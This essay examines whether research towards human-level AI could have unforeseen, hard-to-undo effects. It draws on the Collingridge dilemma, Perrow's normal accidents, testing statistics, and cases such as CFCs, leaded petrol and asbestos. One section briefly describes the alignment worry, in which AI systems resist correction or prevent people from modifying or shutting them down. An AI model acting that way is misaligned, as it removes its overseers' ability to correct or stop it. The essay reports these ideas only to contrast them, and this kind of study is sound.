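# Could research towards human-level AI have unforeseen consequences that society cannot easily undo?

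## What does the argument claim?

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. One concern about research towards it comes from the history of other inventions. People who introduce a complex technology do not know everything it will do once millions of others are using it. Some harms appear only after households, firms and governments have come to depend on the technology, when those harms are much harder to undo than they would have been to prevent. The usual example is social media and its effect on democratic politics after 2016. Human-level AI might follow the same pattern on a larger scale.

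Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Complex technologies in wide use have effects that their makers did not predict.
2. Some serious harms among those effects show only after wide use.
3. By the time those harms show, they are hard to undo.
4. Human-level AI would be more general and more complex than earlier technologies.

Therefore, research towards human-level AI could have serious consequences that nobody expected and that society cannot easily undo.

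A harm is hard to undo if reversing it would cost far more, or take far longer, than preventing it would have. Premise 3 doesn't require the harm to be permanent, so one that a country could repair in forty years at great expense would count.

Premise 2 depends on the word "use". Society-wide effects appear only when many people use a technology at once. If such effects exist, neither waiting nor even careful laboratory tests and small trials will reveal them, and people will discover the harm only by adopting the technology that causes it.

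The four premises also leave out a step the argument needs, which is that the research ends in deployment, meaning the use of a system outside the organisation that built it. Without deployment, research cannot have society-wide effects. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article about environmental and safety regulation, counts the risks that scientific research itself imposes among those that societies have managed comparatively well. Someone who expected laboratories to build human-level AI but never deploy it could accept all four premises and reject the conclusion. That seems an unlikely thing to expect of companies that pay for the research in order to sell the result.

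### What counts as human-level AI

The definition above is close to the one in Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world*, which gives the example of a machine that could do the work of a translator, an accountant, a teacher, a therapist or a truck driver, and could also do research and develop new technologies. Researchers who need something to measure use more precise definitions. One common version requires software that can carry out at least 90% or 99% of the economically relevant tasks that people do. An easier version requires only that it can do what a person working remotely at a computer can do. The term "human-level" is slightly misleading, because computers already store and process information on a scale that no person can match, so the first system to equal people at everything would surpass them at many things.

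A rival concept, transformative AI, means AI powerful enough to change the world as much as agriculture or the industrial revolution did. It would be the wrong starting point here because it assumes large effects by definition, so the argument couldn't then present them as a finding. Human-level AI is defined by what a system can do, which leaves its effects open. Our World in Data points out that AI might also transform the world before it reaches human level, and nothing in the premises limits the worry to systems that have reached it.

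Premise 4 combines generality and complexity, but a technology can have one without the other. A technology is general if people can put it to many uses, and complex if it has many parts that affect one another. Paper is general but not complex, and a jet engine is the reverse. Generality probably matters more for AI, because a system that can do the work of accountants, teachers and therapists enters many institutions at about the same time. The claim that more uses mean more surprises is plausible, but it is a separate judgement.

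### The Collingridge dilemma

Premises 1 to 3, the middle of the argument, apply to other technologies as well as AI. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the best-known statement of them in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easy to change while its effects are unknown but hard to change once they are known, a problem that people who study technology policy call the Collingridge dilemma.

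The philosopher Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, sets out the reasoning. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that the harm exists or is coming, and they must be able to change the technology so as to avoid it. Collingridge thought that one or both of these conditions usually fail. Early on, not enough is known about the social harm to justify interfering. Later, in his words, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". So the dilemma has an information half and a power half. Collingridge never wrote it out as a formal argument, but Croy does, roughly like this:

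- Either people try to control a technology by predicting its consequences, or they try to control it by reacting to the consequences as they unfold.
- Prediction fails because it is unreliable.
- Reaction fails because the developed technology has become rigid.
- So the attempt at control fails either way.

Collingridge used the motor car as his example. In 1908 engineers and legislators could easily have changed its design and use, but on his account they could not foresee air pollution, lead in petrol or the car's effects on social life. Decades later the damage was well known, but changing the car meant changing much else too. By then the car was entrenched, meaning that people, firms and institutions had arranged themselves around it and made it hard to remove.

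The harms of a technology often become clear only after it has become hard to control, and bad luck is not the only reason. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the benefits of an innovation tend to be expected, concrete and immediate, and to go to identifiable people, who therefore adopt it eagerly, while its harms tend to be unexpected, diffuse and delayed, and to fall on everyone. For example, a buyer in 1908 could see what a car would do for him, but nobody was in a position to foresee how a hundred million cars would affect the air, or had much reason to investigate it.

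Taken literally, the dilemma implies that no technology can be controlled, which is false. Industrial countries have cut many kinds of pollution and made flying very safe. The same law review article credits much of the environmental success to familiarity. A new machine may burn or leak substances whose behaviour chemists already understand, so regulators can foresee the danger. Croy similarly objects that prediction comes in degrees. The consequences of the electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908, and most technologies fall between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, find that the dilemma rests on assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and remark that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" meant. This vagueness matters because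 the dilemma is inescapable only if there is no middle period in which people know enough to act and can still do so without great expense or difficulty.

These objections leave a tension between knowledge and control that is severe for some technologies and mild for others. That is enough to support the argument, which claims only that research towards human-level AI could have unforeseen consequences that society cannot easily undo. AI also looks like one of the severe cases. *Social Control of Technological Risks* includes among the hardest risks to manage those that depend on how people and politics respond to an innovation, and those that come from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined capabilities. Human-level AI fits both descriptions fairly well, since it could do most office jobs and we have no systematic way to predict what people would do with it.

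Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. Collingridge proposed ways of keeping technologies controllable, and did not present the dilemma as a reason for despair.

### Three senses of "unforeseen"

Sometimes nobody has imagined the effect at all. In *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2019) lists four worries that a thoughtful person might have had about nuclear weapons before anyone built them: that governments would use them deliberately, that they would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be much larger than expected, and that they would destabilise politics. The list does not include nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities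 might cause. A commenter on the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong gives nuclear winter as an example of a danger that people at the time could not have predicted.

In other cases, somebody has imagined the harm and warned about it publicly, but the people building and adopting the technology have gone ahead anyway. An unheeded warning like this is a different kind of failure, because the information was available.

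People may also foresee the kind of effect a technology will have but not its scale. Collingridge's motor car is arguably an example, whatever he thought himself. Anyone standing behind a car in 1908 could smell the exhaust, but nobody could tell from a single car what the air would be like in a city with a million of them.

The premises need only a broad definition of "unforeseen", under which an effect counts if the people who built and adopted the technology did not expect it, even if someone else had warned of it. All three situations meet this definition. An old article that predicted some harm therefore does not refute premise 1, but it does affect which remedy makes sense, because more research into possible effects helps little when the problem was that nobody listened to the warning.

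It can also be hard to tell an unimagined harm from an unheeded warning. Collingridge claimed that too little is known early on *to warrant* controlling a technology, and a prediction alone may not meet that standard. This will probably be the normal situation with AI. The same commenter on Ngo's post once counted nearly a hundred distinct risks from AI. With so many risks already listed, almost any harm that AI does will be one that someone predicted. The people who ignored the prediction will be able to say, with some justification, that they had nearly a hundred other warnings to consider and no way of telling which was right.

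### Misuse, and machines with goals of their own

This argument is easy to confuse with two better-known arguments about AI. The first, about misuse, is that people will deliberately use AI to do harm, for example by spreading political disinformation or running mass surveillance. The second is about AI systems that pursue their own goals, or pursue the goals people gave them in ways nobody wanted, and that resist correction. Researchers call the task of preventing this the alignment problem.

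According to the argument from unforeseen effects, the combined result of many people using AI could be something that no user wanted, even if every user meant well and every system did exactly what its user asked. Cars, for example, took drivers where they wanted to go but also polluted the air, which the drivers did not intend.

The arguments also differ over why the harm would be hard to undo. In the oldest version of the alignment worry, as Ngo states it, a system that has exceeded human ability prevents people from modifying it or shutting it down. In the argument described here, people can still switch the system off, but they do not because their hospitals, payrolls and schools run on it and stopping would be too disruptive. This argument would therefore still apply if the alignment problem were completely solved, and objections to it do not make misaligned AI less likely.

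The argument overlaps in places with concerns about alignment and misuse, but it does not depend on the cases they share. Our World in Data describes the alignment problem as a matter of unintended consequences, and losing control of a system would certainly be an effect that its makers had not planned. Ngo counts the invention of a technology that destroys humanity through bad luck or carelessness as misuse.

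A more closely related argument is "powerful black boxes", from *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a list by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Each argument on the list is a separate case for thinking that AI might destroy humanity or its prospects. According to this one, developers produce present-day AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them towards the behaviour they want, without understanding the mechanisms that result. Such systems are more likely to do undesired things, which may be catastrophic if the systems are powerful. That argument depends on developers not understanding how the machine works inside. The argument from unforeseen effects concerns what happens outside the machine, and would hold even if its designers understood every part, just as the petrol engine had unforeseen effects although engineers understood how it worked. It is also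 easier to establish, since a harm can be serious and hard to reverse without threatening human survival.

### Ngo's argument from large impacts

Ngo wrote his post after a conference in January 2019, where he found the attendees' reasons for caring about AI safety surprisingly varied. He sorted the reasons into six arguments, roughly from most specific to most general, without necessarily endorsing any of them. The last is the "argument from large impacts". According to this argument, artificial general intelligence (AGI, a near-synonym of human-level AI) will probably have a very large effect on the world, even if people are very uncertain about how it will arrive, so investigating how to direct that effect could be very valuable.

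Ngo gives a weak and a strong version of the argument. In the weak version, AGI will be at least as big an economic jump as the industrial revolution, and will therefore affect the long-term course of history. The strong version adds that humans would become the second most intelligent species on the planet and could expect to lose control of their future. He later added a note to the LessWrong copy that merges the strong version with several of the alignment arguments into a single "second species" argument and does not mention the weak version.

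The weak version is the one that resembles the argument from unforeseen effects, in that neither depends on a detailed account of how AI will behave. Ngo concedes that nobody knows what form the impact would take, but holds that it would be large. In the argument from unforeseen effects, the uncertainty itself creates the danger, because people adopt a technology before they know what it does. The weak version also doesn't specify whether the impact would be good or bad, or whether anyone could reverse it, so someone could accept it and still look forward to the results. Premises 2 and 3 add the claim that there are harms that appear late and persist.

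### How much follows from "could"

The argument concludes that research towards human-level AI *could* have unforeseen consequences that society cannot easily undo. To establish this, it would nearly be enough to point to a few well-documented cases of lasting harm that nobody expected, and to give some reason to think that AI resembles those technologies in the relevant ways. But the conclusion settles very little about what anyone should do, because most ambitious research could have such consequences, including a good deal that everyone is glad of.

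Someone who wants to conclude that the research is a mistake, or that governments should slow it down, needs some estimate of how likely lasting, unexpected harm is and how severe it would be. Estimating the likelihood requires counting the complex technologies that spread without doing such harm as well as those that did it. Croy argues against Collingridge that past experience makes it reasonable to expect mistakes, but that the mistakes may be trivial or rare, and that merely expecting some mistake cannot justify expensive precautions.

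Premise 1 does not establish that harms will outweigh benefits, because unexpected effects can be welcome. *Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts that the main and intended effects of innovation are usually benefits, but it gives a reason to suspect that the unexpected effects are worse on average than the expected ones. People adopt a technology for the benefits they can already see, so harms are over-represented among the effects they have not seen. The article draws mainly on environmental cases, however, and AI may not follow the pattern, since a machine that can do scientific research might produce unusually many unexpected benefits.

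Last, there has to be something useful that people can do. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, doubts that an Englishman in 1780 could have done much to make the industrial revolution go well for people living now, even if he saw clearly that it mattered. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) adds a premise that AI "currently looks tractable to influence", and Ngo guesses that a faster transition would concentrate power in fewer hands and so make the outcome easier to steer. Neither answer quite fits the present argument, because steering an outcome requires some idea of what to avoid. If nobody has imagined the harm, the only measures that can help are those that don't depend on knowing which harm is coming.

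## Why do the effects of complex technologies escape prediction?

In a 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, the American sociologist Robert Merton gave five reasons why deliberate acts so often have results that the people acting did not expect: ignorance, error, pressing immediate interest, basic values, and predictions that change what they predict.

The simplest reason is ignorance. Early X-ray workers tested their machines on their own hands because nobody yet knew that the rays cause cancer. Merton did not treat all ignorance as a failing, since finding things out takes time and people often have to act on what they know. Error occurs when the facts are available but people reason badly from them, often by assuming that what worked before will work again. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues,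 2009) gives an example from the space shuttle Challenger. NASA agreed to launch it in cold weather partly because managers trusted a backup seal to hold if the main one failed, but the failure of the main seal caused the backup to fail too.

Merton described pressing immediate interest as wanting the intended result so much that one does not look for others. Before it lost another shuttle, Columbia, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for finishing the International Space Station, while its managers said that safety came first. Basic values also lead people to disregard consequences, but out of duty. In Merton's example, taken from Max Weber's account of Protestantism, believers worked hard and lived frugally because their faith required it. This made them rich, and their wealth weakened their frugality.

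Lastly, a public prediction can change what people do. Merton thought that Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers had encouraged them to organise, which slowed the trend he forecast. More recently, engineers warned that the "millennium bug" would make many computers fail when the year 2000 began. Firms and governments repaired them, and little went wrong. A warning that people heeded can therefore look like a false alarm, which makes the record of past warnings hard to interpret.

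Of the sources on Merton's list, only ignorance and error are failures of knowledge. People driven by an interest or a value may carry on even when told what will happen, which helps explain why warnings go unheeded. But the list covers any deliberate act, from passing a law to digging a well, so it doesn't explain why complex technologies should be especially hard to predict.

### Failures that combine

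Charles Perrow, in *Normal Accidents* (1984), offered an explanation based on two properties of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts sit close together, serve several purposes and feed back on one another, and operators have to infer much of what is happening from indirect signs. Small failures can then combine in ways that nobody planned for. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot wait, the steps have a fixed order and there is little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene.

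A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, because engineers can understand a failure even if they cannot stop it. Perrow argued that systems with both properties, such as nuclear power stations, will eventually have accidents that no amount of care could prevent. He called these "normal accidents", meaning that they are inherent in the system, though they may be rare.

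His main example was the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. According to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, it began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps stopped sending water to the steam generators that remove heat from the reactor core. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. Pressure rose in the cooling system around the core, and a relief valve opened to lower it, also as designed. But the valve then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it as steam.

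The operators did not know this, because the control room indicator showed the valve as closed. As Perrow explains in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the indicator registered only whether a signal had gone to the valve, not the valve's position. No instrument measured the water level in the core, since the vessel was always full in normal operation. The operators judged the level from a separate tank, the pressuriser, where the water was high and rising. They feared filling that tank completely, which can cause serious damage, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, more than 800 gallons a minute were then leaving the cooling system and only 50 were going in. Over half the core melted, but little radiation escaped. The average dose to the two million people nearby was about a sixth of that from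 a chest X-ray.

In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow counts four failures in this sequence and says that the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Designers cannot try every combination of parts in advance. Staff at the plant testified that it had one or two thousand valves, and a thousand valves can form about 500,000 pairs, 166 million sets of three and 41 billion sets of four. Most of those combinations are harmless, and engineers can rule out many by reasoning. Adding safety devices also adds parts, and therefore more combinations. At Chernobyl in 1986, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

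Still, people in the industry had foreseen much of what happened at Three Mile Island. In 1977 Carlyle Michelson, an engineer at another utility, described in a memo how operators might misread a rising water level in the pressuriser and leave the core short of water. In September of that year operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio made this mistake, but the plant was running at about 9% of capacity and came to no harm. Engineers at the company that had built both reactors then proposed warning every plant with the same equipment, but their colleagues were still passing the memo from office to office when the accident happened.

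Perrow replies that these warnings stand out only in hindsight. The regulator received about 2,000 reports of safety-related events a year and had no reasonable way to analyse them. He also points out that when the company finally issued new instructions, they proved dangerous at another plant, and the company had to revise them back towards the old ones. His reply is only partly convincing, because the engineers who wrote the memo identified the right danger and pressed the point for months. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, questions whether even this accident fits the theory.

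### Organisations that rarely fail

A group of researchers in California thought Perrow too pessimistic. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied flight operations on aircraft carriers, which they considered the most extreme and least stable activity their group had examined. Carriers nevertheless have few accidents for such dangerous work. The group argued that this was because some organisations, which they called high-reliability organisations, train constantly, treat small problems as warnings and duplicate important checks. For example, at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops a landing aircraft, and the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can call off a landing.

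Leveson and colleagues doubt that other organisations could copy this. The crews the researchers studied knew almost everything about their equipment, which had changed slowly over some 75 years. They also worked in peacetime, when a captain can cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. A company introducing a new technology lacks that long experience and usually isn't as free to stop. The later book *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original studies looked at units within larger organisations, which may not have represented the whole.

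Leveson and colleagues are equally critical of Perrow. They point out that his classification puts nuclear weapons and airliners among the most accident-prone systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and flying is very safe. Mining, which he placed among the simpler and looser systems, has always been dangerous. The point about mining seems unfair, because Perrow's theory concerns accidents that arise from interactions, and he attributes mining accidents to the ordinary failure of single parts. The point about weapons and airliners is stronger. In 1981 he expected about sixteen more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the United States within five years. People count near accidents differently, but *Social Control of Technological Risks*, published decades later, lists Three Mile Island as the country's only large commercial reactor failure.

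Perrow concedes that Challenger, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill and the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, were not normal accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. That leaves few famous disasters for the theory to explain. He also took some comfort from the millennium bug, because many small systems failed but the failures stayed isolated, which suggested to him that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

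So Perrow probably overestimated how often complex systems fail badly, but his critics accept his main point about prediction. Leveson and colleagues call it "obvious and correct" that engineers cannot fully plan for or test the interactions in very complex systems. They go further and argue that an accident can happen without anything breaking. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, was lost although every part worked as specified. When its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, as engineers expected. The software followed its specification, treated the signal as a landing, and switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The designers had not considered how the legs and the engine software would affect each other.

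The good safety record of reactors and airliners also has causes that many technologies lack. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes it to a small number of sites or highly standardised designs, technically competent operators and a danger that everyone recognises. A consumer product that spreads to hundreds of millions of homes may have none of these.

### The limits of a clean test

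Unlike an accident, a harm that affects a few users in every ten thousand may go unnoticed, and a test can easily miss it.

Suppose a company tests a product on 3,000 people and none of them is harmed. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is almost exactly 1 in 1,000. This value of *p* is the usual 95% upper bound, and for any test in which nobody is harmed, it is approximately 3 divided by the number of people tested. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the product harms no more than 1 person in 1,000. But if 1.2 billion people use it, it could still harm 1.2 million of them.

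The bound is a worst case, and the true number might be zero. But a test can easily miss substantial harms. If the product harms 1 person in 10,000, a test on 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of finding nothing, and 120,000 of the 1.2 billion users will be harmed. To bring the bound down to 1 in a million, the company would need three million testers, and even if none of them were harmed, as many as 1,200 users still could be.

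This calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the testers resemble the eventual users, that the harm appears before the test ends, and that anyone who sees the harm will recognise it. Suppose the danger applies only to a group that makes up 1% of the population. About 30 of the 3,000 testers will belong to that group, and even if all 30 are unharmed, the true rate of harm within it could be nearly 1 in 10. Increases in common conditions are even harder to detect. If 5% of people become depressed in a given year without the product, and the product raises this to 5.1%, researchers would need roughly 750,000 people with the product and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Among 1.2 billion users, that difference is again 1.2 million people.

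### Effects that appear only when everyone joins in

A larger trial reduces all of these statistical problems, but it does not help predict society-wide effects, because the control group lives in a world that the technology has not yet changed.

Researchers could test an AI tool for writing school essays by giving it to one randomly chosen pupil in each of a thousand schools and comparing each pupil's results with those of a similar pupil who doesn't have it. If the tool raised the average mark from 60 to 70, the pupils who had it would move from the middle of the class towards the top, and more of them would win university places. The researchers would correctly conclude that the tool helps the pupils who use it.

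Now every pupil gets the tool. All the marks rise by ten points, nobody's rank changes, and the universities have as many places as before, so the advantage in admissions disappears. Teachers can no longer tell from an essay who can write, so universities stop relying on essays and schools put more weight on supervised exams. Pupils may practise writing less, since essays no longer count for much. Some of these changes might be good, but none could have shown up in the trial, when teachers were still reading essays that nearly all their pupils had written themselves.

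Simple algebra shows that the problem is general. Let *a* be the effect on a pupil of using the tool herself, and *b* the effect on every pupil, user or not, when all pupils use it. If a share *s* of pupils use it and the second effect is proportional to *s*, a user's result changes by *a* + *bs* and a non-user's by *bs*. The trial measures the difference, which is *a* for any *s*, but the effect of giving the tool to everyone is *a* + *b*. In the example, the tool moves a lone user up the ranking and everyone else's use of it moves her back down, so *a* and *b* cancel out. Comparing users with non-users after the tool has spread doesn't reveal *b* either, because the second effect is the same for both groups.

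Researchers can learn about some effects by giving the technology to whole schools or towns and comparing them with others. This would show what happens inside a school when every pupil has the tool, but not how universities respond, because they admit pupils from all the schools. To measure national effects, researchers would have to compare countries, but there are only about two hundred, and they trade with and imitate one another. That leaves learning by adoption, in which people discover the harms through real use.

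The predicted effect of self-driving cars on emissions depends on whether we consider a single car or everyone's travel. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, cites an estimate that automation cuts a car's operating emissions by 21% on average. But self-driving cars also make travel less tedious, and estimates of the extra distance households would travel range from 2% to 47%. Together, these estimates imply that total emissions from driving could fall by about 19% or rise by about 16%, though this range is only a rough guide because the estimates come from different studies. A trial that lent households self-driving cars and recorded their mileage would detect part of the effect, but it would not detect people moving further from work because everyone's commute had become easier, or bus routes closing for lack of passengers.

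### Uses that the designers did not intend

Testers can examine only the uses they think of. When Thomas Edison listed possible uses for his phonograph in 1878, he put taking dictation first and music some way below it, but customers preferred music.

Ultrasound scanning had graver consequences. Doctors adopted it to check on the health of a pregnancy, which it does safely and accurately. It can also show the sex of the fetus, and in countries where many families wanted sons, some used it to decide whether to have an abortion. In the 2000s China recorded close to 120 boys born for every 100 girls, when about 105 is normal. A clinical trial would have found nothing wrong with the scanner. The harm arose because families used it for a different purpose, and it became a problem for the whole society because so many of them made the same choice.

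Users greatly outnumber designers, so they are likely to find uses the designers did not expect. A company can hire outsiders to look for such uses before release. They will find some, but they are less likely to find uses that depend on circumstances that do not exist yet, such as a new law or another product later combined with this one.

Better testing could help most with simple ignorance and rare harms, because larger, longer and more varied trials would reveal more effects, though they would cost more. It could also reduce the problem of interacting parts if engineers tested whole systems and deliberately caused several faults at once. The number of possible combinations limits how much such tests can cover, and Leveson and colleagues put more faith in design, such as removing unnecessary complexity and separating parts so that a failure in one cannot spread.

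It could do little about effects that depend on everyone using the technology, or about predictions that change people's behaviour once they hear them. It also doesn't address the interests and values Merton describes, which can keep people from acting on what somebody already knows. For example, the operators at Davis-Besse had in effect tested for the Three Mile Island failure a year and a half before it happened, and the manufacturer's own engineers had understood the result.

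## How often did earlier technologies do lasting harm that nobody foresaw?

People had warned about some of the most harmful technologies of the last 150 years, as engineers had before the accident at Three Mile Island, but nobody foresaw the harm from others. The table shows when each of five uses of technology became widespread, when someone first gave a credible warning, when most experts agreed with it, and when governments acted effectively.

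| Technology and harm | First wide use | First credible warning | Scientific consensus | Effective action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (lung disease, cancer) | 1880s–1890s | 1898 | 1930 for lung scarring, 1964 for the cancer mesothelioma | 1998–99 (British and EU bans) |
| Leaded petrol (lead poisoning) | 1923 | 1922–25 | About 1980 | 1975–96 in the United States, 2021 in the last country |
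| Chlorofluorocarbons (ozone loss) | 1930s | 1974 | 1988 | 1987 (Montreal Protocol) |
| Antibiotics in medicine (resistant bacteria) | 1944–45 | 1945 | 1950s | None that has halted the spread |
| Antibiotics in animal feed (resistant bacteria) | Early 1950s | 1950s | 1990s | 2006 (EU ban on use for growth) |

The dates of consensus are the roughest, since experts rarely change their minds all at once.

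### A surprise and an unheeded warning

Around 1930, chemists working for General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators because existing coolants could catch fire or poison people. CFCs did neither, since they hardly react with anything. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam too. The British scientist James Lovelock found traces of them in the air over the Atlantic and wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard".

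A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, which were safe in a kitchen because they were so stable, would for the same reason drift unchanged into the stratosphere. There, ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms, each of which could destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that screens out much of the radiation that causes skin cancer. No trial on people who owned refrigerators would have revealed this danger, because the damage would happen twenty kilometres up.

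The worst effect was a surprise even after this warning. In 1985 Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that more than a third of the ozone over their station was disappearing each spring, which no model had predicted. By then some governments had taken small steps. The University of Leicester's chronology, *Ozone and CFC's*, dates the American ban on CFCs in aerosols to 1978 and a voluntary European limit on production to 1979. In 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic hole, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to halve CFC production. They soon strengthened it into a complete phase-out.

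Some scientists did foresee harm from leaded petrol. Thomas Midgley, the engineer who later led the work on CFCs, found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In 1922, before the fuel went on sale, a scientist in the US Public Health Service warned that it could threaten public health. In 1924, five workers died at a New Jersey refinery that was making the additive. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. A government committee examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and in 1926 found no good reason for a ban. It advised further studies, which the government left largely to the industry.

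CFCs are good evidence that a harm can go unforeseen and become apparent only after wide use. For more than forty years, no manufacturer, regulator or critic had thought of the harm they would do. Leaded petrol barely counts as unforeseen, even in the broad sense. Its buyers did not expect to be poisoned, but its makers knew that the additive was dangerous in concentrated form, and Midgley had needed time off to recover from lead poisoning. The makers claimed that exhaust would be too dilute to matter. Leaded petrol is better evidence that a harm can become hard to undo, though Henderson had predicted that too.

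Better knowledge of atmospheric chemistry might have revealed the danger of CFCs sooner. But the people who could have stopped leaded petrol had already heard the warning and had reasons to discount it.

Governments took 13 years to act on the warning about CFCs, whose harm came as a surprise, but about 50 to start removing lead from petrol and a century to ban asbestos, despite early warnings about both. The comparison is a little unfair, since the earliest warnings rested on thinner evidence and an early warning leaves more room for delay. But governments acted on CFCs before there was a consensus, while Britain banned asbestos more than thirty years after most experts had accepted that it causes mesothelioma. In these cases, how hard the technology was to give up seems to have mattered more than whether anyone foresaw the harm.

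### Warnings that covered only part of the harm

Early warnings about asbestos were ignored, but some of its harm also came as a surprise. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, trace the first warning to Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector. In 1898 she reported that the dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers. A British government inquiry in 1930 found scarred lungs in a quarter of the 363 workers it studied, and in two-thirds of those who had worked with asbestos for twenty years or more. Britain introduced rules on dust in 1931, but inspectors had brought only two prosecutions under them by 1968.

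Nobody in 1898 had warned that asbestos could cause cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa linked it to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the disease, which appeared about forty years later on average. Some victims had never worked with asbestos but had played on waste dumps as children.

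This long delay made the danger easy to dismiss. Factories gradually became less dusty, so whenever evidence emerged about workers from twenty or thirty years earlier, managers could reply that conditions had since improved. Nobody could check whether the new conditions were safe until another twenty or thirty years had passed. In 1906 a doctor told a government committee that the disease was becoming less likely because employers were taking more care, and people were still making the same argument in the 1960s.

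Gee and Greenberg point out that if employers had controlled the dust to prevent lung scarring, they would also have prevented many of the cancers. A measure against a known harm can therefore protect people from an unknown one, but only when both harms have the same cause. Even if inspectors had enforced the 1931 rules, they would have prevented less cancer than broader rules could have, because they covered only parts of manufacturing and left out the builders and insulation workers who used the product.

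Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned that bacteria could become resistant to it just as the drug was becoming widely available. In his Nobel lecture of December 1945, he imagined a man who takes too little penicillin for a sore throat and breeds resistant bacteria. The man infects his wife, who dies because the drug no longer works. By 1948, more than half of the staphylococcus strains tested at one London hospital resisted penicillin.

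Farmers then repeated the mistake on a larger scale. *Swann Song* (Kirchhelle, 2018) describes how they began using antibiotics widely in the early 1950s to make animals grow faster on less feed, and how critics soon said the practice was breeding resistant bacteria. In 1969 a British committee recommended restrictions, but experts still disagreed. *Antibiotics in Animal Husbandry*, a study from the same period by OHE, an institute that the British drug industry had founded, suggested that resistance from low doses in feed might remain "little more than a theoretical hazard".

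Fleming asked people to use penicillin carefully, not to give it up. Antibiotics have saved far more people than resistance has killed so far, and slower adoption in 1945 would have killed many people. When people ignore a warning about a technology, they may use it badly but still be right to adopt it.

### Reversing the damage

The most successful repair has been that of the ozone layer. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, an update from the UN weather agency, reports that ozone-destroying substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Even with one of the most successful environmental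 treaties ever signed, the full repair would take almost eighty years.

The world was also lucky. Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited good fortune more than good judgement. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, thought that if manufacturers had happened to base their products on bromine instead, an ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone could explain it.

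Banning lead in petrol quickly reduced new exposure. In the United States, the average amount of lead in people's blood fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. But nobody can reverse the harm that lead did to the brains of children who grew up before then.

Deaths from asbestos will continue for decades after the bans. Around 2000, researchers expected another 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in western Europe over the following 35 years. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. The estimate comes from a study for the campaign group Greenpeace, but a large reduction is plausible because the disease takes so long to appear.

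Antibiotic resistance can sometimes be reduced. Denmark banned the antibiotic avoparcin from animal feed in 1995, and within five years the proportion of one common chicken gut bacterium that was resistant to the drug fell from about 73% to 6%. But worldwide, resistant bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.27 million deaths in 2019.

All of these harms were hard to undo, but some were much harder than others. The ozone layer can recover once the chlorine has gone, whereas mesothelioma is almost always fatal.

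### Where the cases come from

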